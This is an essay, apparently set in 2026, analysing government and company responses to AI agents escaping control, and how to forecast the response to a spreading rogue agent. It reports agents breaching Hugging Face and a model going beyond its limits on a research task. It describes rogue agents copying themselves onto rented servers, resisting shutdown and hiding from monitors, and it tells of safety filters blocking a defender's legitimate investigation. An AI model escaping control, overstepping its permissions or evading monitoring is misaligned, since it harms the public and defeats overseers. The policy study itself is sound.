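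In September, Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) says it focused on voluntary steps, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. It imposed almost no burden, so it can't be an over-response, and the idea behind it is sound. METR and Redwood found real weaknesses when OpenAI gave them access. But they could not confirm that OpenAI had fixed everything, and a voluntary accord doesn't oblige any company to let an auditor return and check. The accord is therefore too weak a response, even for someone who thinks the July breach was minor.

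By 4 December, AP reported, lawmakers still had no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into a final law. The proposals fall into several groups:

- **Reporting and audits.** The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from June, would require developers to report incidents and undergo independent audits. It stalled partly over whether it should override state laws.
- **Liability.** Two bills would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking.
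- **Standards for agents.** The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, write rules for finding, identifying and controlling the agents that an organisation uses.
- **Prohibition.** The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would bar the release of superintelligent AI. It would also pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public.

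The standards bill is the most closely related to the incidents of 2026, at least for companies that use agents. *AI After The Midterms* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Jones Walker, calls agent security perhaps the most tractable AI issue for a divided Congress, because the bill turns it into familiar tasks such as keeping logs and controlling access. Lawmakers can agree on these tasks even if they disagree about superintelligence.

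The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is harder to judge. According to Crowell & Moring, its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to enter secured systems without authorisation and to keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down. Those are the abilities people fear in a rogue agent. But the case for the bill rests on how likely a catastrophe is, not on the July breach. Suppose a one-year pause cost $200 billion and halved the expected damage from a $10 trillion catastrophe. The pause would break even if the probability of catastrophe were 200 billion ÷ (0.5 × 10 trillion), or 4%. Someone who puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic does, could reasonably support a pause, while someone who thinks the danger is a fantasy would call it ruinous. The hacking of five companies is weak evidence for either view.

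### What the election changed

In November, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. According to Lau and colleagues, their majorities will be at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They will need four Republican votes in the Senate to end a filibuster, and 11 in the Senate and about 30 in the House to override a veto. Jones Walker therefore expects the new Congress to investigate, to fund federal agencies or withhold money from them, and to delay the president's plans, but not to enact a different AI policy without his signature.

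Congress's power over spending could matter more than it sounds, because Congress can pay for more technical staff at the standards agency or make tests and reports a condition of an agency's budget. Bueno de Mesquita's model predicts that governments will neglect hidden measures like these. Hearings with chief executives attract far more attention, and the incoming majority had already promised many of them.

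More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to consult its contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies, work out what happened and advise Congress. It has no power to order any action. But participants in the RAND exercise wanted to know who was to blame before they chose a response, so a body that helps legislators find out quickly could prevent a serious mistake.

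States may do more than Congress. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments, and Nat Purser, of an institute that supports mandatory audits, told AP that several states were already passing AI laws aggressively. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, will join the House in January. State rules can't stop an agent on a server in another country, but they can apply to the developers, who have offices and employees in the United States.

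The delay in the federal response matters as much as its final content. All the bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. A delay from July to January does fairly little harm if no agent is loose, but it becomes harmful if more capable models arrive in the meantime and nobody yet has to report an escape.

### What the votes against data centres were about

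On the day of the congressional elections, voters in ten states decided local measures on data centres. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 measures and reports that voters favoured new limits in 40 of them, though early reports gave slightly different totals. The figure of "over 40" that some lawyers and journalists use seems to cover the whole year. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites a tally by the elections website Ballotpedia in which 46 of the 47 measures decided during 2026 favoured limits.

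Some of the measures against data centres are severe. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that voters in the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard approved outright bans by 76% and 77%. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes a measure in Kansas that bans, for ten years, any data centre using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Many other measures are narrow, applying only above a certain size or for 180 days.

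If fear of rogue agents lay behind these votes, they would be the strongest evidence in 2026 that frightened people demand costly and useless measures. Almost everything known about the voters' motives counts against that:

- An organiser who knocked on doors in northern Florida told Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres.
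- Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, names electricity costs, local control and the rapid growth of AI infrastructure as the main concerns.
- The National Law Review lists power, water, noise and land use.
- A majority of Americans already had concerns about data centres near them in a Gallup poll from May, two months before the breach of Hugging Face.

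The wording of the measures is better evidence than any of these. The most common type limits electricity demand, typically to 25 megawatts, and the Kansas measure limits gallons of water. A town afraid of rogue agents would care what ran on the servers, but these limits apply equally to a data centre that streams films and one that trains AI models. People who distrust AI probably voted for the measures too, since 13% of opponents in an August poll mentioned such distrust, but other people had designed the limits to deal with power and water.

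The ballot measures were not a response to rogue agents, so a forecaster shouldn't count them as a misdirected one. Whether they are sensible energy policy depends on how much tax revenue and how many jobs a town loses. They would barely affect an escaped agent, at most slightly raising the rent that it and every other customer pays for existing servers.

The votes on data center measures show how people vote on something they care about. Opponents of the measures outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1, according to Data Center Resistance, a group that tracks the issue and, judging by its name, opposes data centers. Even if the true ratio was 10 to 1, voters were hard to sway. Support for slowing AI down looked much less firm in the September polls, perhaps because most voters have never encountered a rogue agent but see higher electricity bills every month.

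Senators seem to have drawn the same conclusion. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that changes federal permitting rules and tells energy regulators to protect households from the costs of supplying data centres. No AI safety bill received a comparable vote that autumn. Politicians may still combine the two issues. William Lawrence, a newly elected Democratic congressman from Michigan, built his campaign on opposing a local data centre and also called for a pause in AI development.

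### Whether anyone panicked

Hugging Face used AI agents to investigate the intrusion into its systems, although research on algorithm aversion suggests that organisations that see AI agents go wrong might abandon even well-behaved ones. A system that uses language models to sort security alerts had detected the intruder. The company's agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of the usual days, and it advised others to have a capable model ready before an attack. Hugging Face is an AI company, however, and a victim such as a hospital might react differently.

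AP describes lobbying in December by a new group called Irreplaceable, which wants to halt all frontier AI development. It is pursuing this large demand by ordinary political means, spending at least $1 million on a campaign modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement.

The best example of an excessive precaution came in June, before the July breach. According to the Bloomberg editorial, the White House imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models and pressed OpenAI to withhold one of its own, without publicly explaining why. The companies later released the models with tight limits on cybersecurity work. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, safety filters that couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker blocked its requests. It had to use a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines.

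The editorial blames the government's policy for this, a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Hugging Face blamed the companies' filters, which might have blocked the requests even without the policy, and said that its experience was not an argument against such safeguards. Still, the case shows that a precaution against AI-assisted hacking can slow defenders down. If officials responded to the next escape by ordering every company to tighten its filters, they could make the agent harder to catch. Giving a list of approved investigators full access would avoid most of that problem.

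### How serious the incidents were

Whether these responses were too strong or too weak depends on what the incidents showed. One reading, set out in the Bloomberg editorial, is that the incidents were mostly human mistakes in running a test. OpenAI had switched off the models' normal safeguards to measure what they could do. The agents were trying to pass the test, as people had told them to, and OpenAI had supplied their tools and failed to contain them. Another reading is that the damage was modest partly because of luck, and that the same mistakes with a more capable model could be catastrophic.

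The table applies the test under each reading. Two bills in the table have not passed, but it includes them because people cite them as examples of panic or of necessary action.

| Response | If the incidents were faulty tests | If they were near misses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring, from August | About right, but late | About right, but late |
| OpenAI's training pauses | Somewhat too much | About right, possibly too short |
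| Voluntary White House accord | Too little | Far too little |
| No federal reporting or audit law by December | Too little | Far too little |
| AI Kill Switch Act, as drafted | Misdirected, though cheap | Misdirected, and too little |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Far too much | Possibly about right |

The two readings differ on pauses and bans, but both call for Congress to act. The editorial describes the problem as fixable and warns against fear of a robot uprising, but it still urges Congress to consider confidential reporting of serious incidents and to require outside audits of companies' security. Marcus, who puts most of the blame on careless companies, wants binding standards and criminal liability. Neither proposes anything close to a ban. Congress had done none of this by December, so it under-responded even by the standards of people who weren't especially frightened.

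The disagreement over whether the response was too strong or too weak depends mostly on how fast the danger is growing. Suppose companies lose control of five agents every six months, and each escape has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million every six months, or $2 billion over two years. If the chance doubles every six months as models improve, the two-year total is $7.5 billion. A measure that cost $3 billion and prevented half the damage would be a clear over-response if the chance stayed constant, because it would prevent only $1 billion of damage. If the chance doubled every six months, the measure would prevent $3.75 billion and be worth taking.

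Better containment could cancel out that growth, and OpenAI did get better at detection. Hugging Face had to discover the July intrusion itself, while OpenAI's own system detected the September problem within 15 minutes. People still took hours to act on the alert. Stopping an agent may also be harder to improve than detecting one, because it depends on tired engineers agreeing to interrupt expensive work for what could be a false alarm.

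The September incident is also some evidence against the faulty-test explanation, that OpenAI told its agents to hack and then failed to contain them. The model in that incident was doing an ordinary research task, not a hacking test, and it went outside its limits to finish the task. Its offence, asking a chatbot for help, was trivial, but the faulty-test explanation doesn't account for it. If OpenAI's search of its records finds more such cases outside hacking tests, it will be hard to keep treating the problem as a few badly run experiments.

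## How to forecast the response to a rogue agent that is still spreading

The public learned about the worst incident of 2026 after it was over. If an agent were still copying itself, people would be frightened while officials were still deciding what to do, so the 2026 record is only a partial guide. A forecaster can make a better forecast by working out who could stop the agent, how the pressure on them would change over time, and how likely each step needed to stop it is.

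The question also needs an answer that somebody can check. "Within 14 days of the first confirmed copy, will somebody take measures that reach most of the machines running the agent?" is a better question than "Will the government take it seriously?", which has no such answer.

### Who can stop the copies

In the earlier example of an agent that rents servers from several cloud companies with stolen money, five kinds of decision-maker matter, and public fear affects each of them differently.

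| Decision-maker | What they can stop | How public fear reaches them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Copies on its own servers | Through customers, investors, lawsuits and the prospect of new laws |
| Cloud company | Copies on servers it rents out | Weakly, because few people know which company hosts the agent |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it order companies to stop | Through legislators, ministers and the news |
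| Head of government | Whatever emergency powers cover, possibly whole networks | Directly, through polls and the next election |
| Individual users | Programs on their own devices | Directly |

Public fear puts the most pressure on the head of government, who knows little about where the copies are. The cloud companies could delete copies within hours of finding them, but they would face little public pressure to do so. A large rise in public fear might therefore do little to speed up deletion, the most useful measure. The forecaster should make a separate estimate for each decision-maker and give the most weight to whoever controls the machines the agent is using. If those are rented servers, the cloud companies' actions are a better guide than the president's speeches.

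Some governments would also have a reason to play the problem down. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, participants dealt with FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. Acting against its developer meant admitting that the government had failed. In the second part of the exercise, a rival model with the same abilities became available for anyone to download, so the government lost its leverage. If an escaped agent ran on a model like that, the developer could do very little, and a forecaster could almost ignore the developer.

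Individual users can overreact independently of the government. In two of the four runs of Robot Insurgency, RAND's 2025 exercise on rogue agents, participants discussed how the public would behave. Some thought civilians might have to destroy robots and other connected machines that could be dangerous. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

### How the pressure changes over time

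Forecasters can divide the event into four phases: unexplained signs, a confirmed cause, visible harm and the aftermath. The earlier cases only partly support the idea that the response is more likely to be too weak early and too strong late.

In the first phase, a bank might notice odd logins and a cloud company might find customers who don't exist. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) reports that governments and companies have no shared view of the best warning signs, and no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Without one, an engineer who sees something strange will usually find it reasonable to wait another day, so the response in this phase will probably be too weak.

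In the Robot Insurgency exercise, an attack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. Participants told Smith and colleagues that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. Those who blamed China wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. But if a rogue agent was responsible, the United States would need China's help to lock down networks, and participants doubted that it could do both. If the government wrongly blamed China at first, it could therefore lose that help.

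In the early days, the response is more likely to be too weak if the first signs are technical and attract little attention. If deaths come first, a forecaster should expect strong measures, many of them possibly misdirected.

In the second part of the exercise, a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled agents had caused the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories. In all four runs they wanted to fight back but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also didn't know which infrastructure was most at risk, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors as a starting point.

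Not knowing where an agent has spread can make the response too weak or too strong. Suppose an agent has infected 40 of a country's 4,000 water plants, and officials can't tell which. They can leave all the plants running, which leaves the agent in place, or shut down all 4,000, which is 100 times as many as necessary. They would face this choice whether the public was calm or terrified. With a list of the infected plants, they could avoid both errors.

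Once people can see the harm, over-response becomes more likely, but mainly through lasting rules on AI companies. Containment and preparation may still be too weak, because emergency orders may end too early and legislators may cut the budget for handling the next escape.

The exercise is better evidence about what officials would lack than about how strongly they would react. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation, and nobody lost money or votes by recommending a shutdown. Seventeen of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and nine of the 12 participants in the third run were junior analysts.

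### A worked estimate

As an example with invented figures, suppose there is a 0.7 chance that investigators identify the cause while the agent can still be stopped. If they do, there is a 0.6 chance that public fear becomes a demand for action, and if it does, a 0.4 chance that the people who can stop the copies act in time. The chance of a strong and timely response is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17%.

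If the public were much more frightened and the middle figure rose to 0.9, the result would rise only to about 25%. Even if a public demand were certain, the result would be only 28%, because fear doesn't help anyone identify the cause or delete copies. Raising the last figure from 0.4 to 0.9, with fear at its original level, gives about 38%. If these figures are roughly right, anyone who wants a better response should spend more effort on preparing decision-makers than on alarming voters.

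The estimate leaves out responses that happen without public pressure. OpenAI, for example, paused training in 2026 mainly because of what it had found in its own systems. If there is a 0.2 chance that the right people act in time without public pressure, that adds 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.2, or about 6 percentage points, for a total of about 22%. A more frightened public would raise the total to about 27%, so fear makes even less difference than in the original estimate.

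The steps are also not independent, so multiplying their chances works only if each figure is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. People tend to estimate each step separately, which can cause large errors. Suppose half of all escapes cause obvious harm, and the three chances in those cases are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. In the other half, which are quiet, they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The averages are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, as before. But the chance of a strong and timely response is 49% in the obvious cases and 3% in the quiet ones, which averages 26%, not the 17% that comes from multiplying the averages. Two separate forecasts are more useful than the average, since the forecaster will soon know which kind of escape it is.

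Fear might also lower the chance of acting in time by distracting the people who are needed, for instance if engineers spend the crucial days answering legislators' questions. With the middle figure at 0.9, if that chance drops from 0.4 to less than about 0.27, the result falls below the original 17%, and more fear would make the response worse.

Finally, the estimate assumes the agent is real, so it misses over-response to false alarms. Suppose 20 incidents a year look like a spreading rogue agent and only one is. If the government orders a large shutdown in 10% of the false alarms and 17% of the real cases, it will order about 1.9 shutdowns a year because of false alarms and 0.17 because of real agents, so false alarms would cause more than 90% of its large shutdowns.

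These shutdowns would be errors even though officials couldn't have known which alarms were false. If one alarm in 20 is real, and a real agent has a 10% chance of doing serious harm, then each alarm carries a 0.5% chance of serious harm. That is below the 0.8% at which the $2 billion order in the earlier example breaks even. But if a quick technical check ruled out half the false alarms, the chance in each remaining case would rise to about 0.95%, and the same order would be worth its cost. A forecaster should therefore find out how good the checks are before predicting how a government will treat an alarm.

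### Why 0.4 may be generous

The chance of acting in time depends on preparation, and studies have found little preparation for responding to a rogue AI. Gruetzemacher (2026) observes that extensive work exists on preventing loss of control, but very little on what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds the same imbalance in the safety policies that AI companies publish. The companies have set out what would make them delay a release but not what each would do for the others in an emergency, so they would have the important conversations for the first time during the crisis.

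Companies also have a reason not to prepare. If a cloud company pays staff to stand ready for a rogue agent, it bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone on the internet. Mengesha also cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players had to contribute enough money together to avert a disaster. When they did not know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. Cloud companies facing a new kind of agent would not know how much effort was enough either.

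Delay makes a spreading agent harder to contain. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. RAND surveyed 24 American experts in January and February 2025 about 11 categories of legal and policy measures against catastrophic harm from AI. The experts expressed limited optimism (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*). They answered before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds in either direction.

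Some governments have at least started to plan. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. Officials there would not have to begin by arguing about whether an AI incident can be an emergency, though the listing doesn't mean that anyone has practised a response.

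### The emergency powers in two American bills

Two bills would give the US government explicit power to stop an AI model in an emergency. Neither was law by December 2026. They differ in ways that would affect whether a response is more likely to be too strong or too weak.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
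| What triggers it | A present or impending risk of catastrophe | An incident that has already occurred |
| What it can stop | Development, release or internal use of a model, wholly or partly | The running of a model, or users' access to it, wholly or partly |
| When it expires | After 45 days (provisional) or 90 days (final, renewable) | No expiry date |
| Maximum daily penalty | $10 million per violation | $20 million |

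The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The model must have helped with a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, without warning the developer if the danger is too urgent. The Secretary must give written reasons for a final order and make a new finding, based on current facts, for each renewal. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer has met its conditions or the danger has passed.

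These powers suit the early phase because the Secretary doesn't have to wait for anyone to be hurt. However, the bill doesn't specify how likely a "material" risk has to be, so one Secretary could act on a 0.1% chance of disaster while another could wait for 10%, and both could claim to be following the law.

The bigger gap is that an order may not reach the agent's copies. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them in the restricted activity. A cloud company that had unknowingly rented servers to an escaped agent seems to be none of these. The Secretary could therefore stop the developer from running its model while the copies kept running elsewhere. That would help prevent another escape but do little about the current one.

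According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office, no federal official could use any other power to restrict an advanced model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would discourage improvisation like the export controls on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, explains that the Commerce Department's order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality on that scale, so the order amounted to a worldwide shutdown. The bar on other powers might cause trouble, though, if a court decided that it stopped other agencies from ordering cloud companies to delete copies of a rogue agent.

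The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the government order action only after an incident, but the incident need not have hurt anyone. It would be enough for a model to have interfered with a shutdown instruction, hidden its actions from a monitoring system or pursued a goal that its developer didn't intend. In principle, this trigger comes later than the FRONTIER Act's, but it is easier to meet in practice because an ordinary software fault could fit some of these descriptions.

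The order must be proportionate to the incident, and the company must preserve the model and its records, which investigators would need. A company that objects must still obey in the meantime, and its petition counts as denied if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. Because the order has no expiry date, the government could keep a model switched off by doing nothing, though the company could still go to court.

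The bill also gives a company 15 days to report an incident. If the number of copies and the cost of containment both doubled every week, that cost would rise to about 4.4 times its starting level in 15 days. The break-even probability of the $2 billion order would rise from 0.8% to about 3.5%, so an official who put the chance of harm at 2% would learn of the agent too late to justify the order.

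The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* argues that a compulsory switch would cause disaster. A sudden shutdown could do harm if, for example, hospitals depended on the model. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to a backup or an earlier version.

Either law would also need people to carry it out. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the many tasks that would fall to one new office, including reviewing incident reports, licensing auditors and advising the Secretary on emergency orders. The office would have 180 days to write most of the rules. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill creates a confidential channel for reporting incidents but does not protect the jobs of employees who use it, so an engineer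 who noticed the first unexplained signs of a rogue agent might reasonably keep quiet. Lawmakers may yet change this. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is reworking the bill to expand incident reporting, possibly without the support of Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author.

### Designs that limit both errors

Some features of an emergency plan reduce the risk of responding too strongly or too weakly, mostly by having people make decisions when they are less frightened or less reluctant to act.

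Mengesha proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file "if-then" plans for specified scenarios. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. Organisations might also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act as promised. For example, a cloud company could promise to search all recently opened accounts within 12 hours if an agent starts new copies of itself after its developer has cancelled its passwords.

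A trigger of this kind depends on what the agent does, so public calm or fury cannot easily change it. It also protects officials who act early, because they can point to a rule that others accepted beforehand. But a badly chosen trigger leads to the same mistake every time. Mengesha notes that false alarms erode trust and create pressure to relax the standard, while missed cases let harm build up. Drills would help find bad triggers before a real incident.

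**Graded measures.** Participants in the Robot Insurgency exercise suggested steps that made sense whoever was behind the attack, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. A false alarm does much less harm if officials start with these steps than if they start with a general shutdown. But a slow sequence of small steps also gives a capable agent time to adapt, so the plan should let officials skip to a stronger measure when the agent survives a weaker one.

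**Expiry dates** mainly guard against over-response late in the event. The FRONTIER Act's requirement for a new finding at each renewal is better than a simple deadline, which could end a useful measure while copies of the agent were still running. But ninety days is a long time for a measure that is disruptive every day. An order that closed data centres should probably need renewing after a few days, while a requirement to keep extra logs could safely last a year.

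Both bills require the government to inform Congress when it issues an order. That would help reviewers find excessive orders, but not cases where officials considered an order and decided against it. If reviews covered only orders, they would miss under-response, and officials would learn that refusing was safer. At least when a trigger has been met, officials should also have to record the estimates behind a refusal at the time they make it, so that reviewers can judge the decision without hindsight.

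These designs would mostly make people more likely to use whatever technical ability they have to find copies, but none would create that ability.

### Signs to watch for

While the agent is still spreading, a forecaster will not know how large the danger is, but can still learn from some signs of how officials are making their decisions.

Signs of under-response:

- Officials say they need more information but can't say what it is or when they will have it.
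- Engineers find new copies faster than they delete them, and the measures stay the same.
- Cloud companies learn from the news what they should be searching for.
- The developer announces that the agent is contained, and nobody outside the company has checked.

Signs of over-response:

- Restrictions spread to more companies while the number of copies is falling.
- Officials describe the worst possible outcome and never say how likely they think it is.
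- The government renews an order for the same reasons it gave the first time.

Signs of a misdirected response:

- The government blames a foreign state or a group of criminals before investigators have examined the agent's records.
- The most prominent measures don't affect the machines the agent is using.
- Raids and hearings occupy the engineers who know the agent best.

Signs that a response is too strong can appear alongside signs that it is too weak. A government might close every data centre in one region while nobody has told companies in the next region how to recognise a copy of the agent. The forecaster should record the two errors separately, because combining the signs into a single judgment would hide this.

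The count of running copies is probably the most useful figure to follow, but it could fall either because engineers are deleting copies or because the agent has become better at hiding them. One way to tell is to have a separate team search machines that the engineers have already cleared. If the team finds copies there, the official count is too low, and it is too early to call continuing restrictions excessive.
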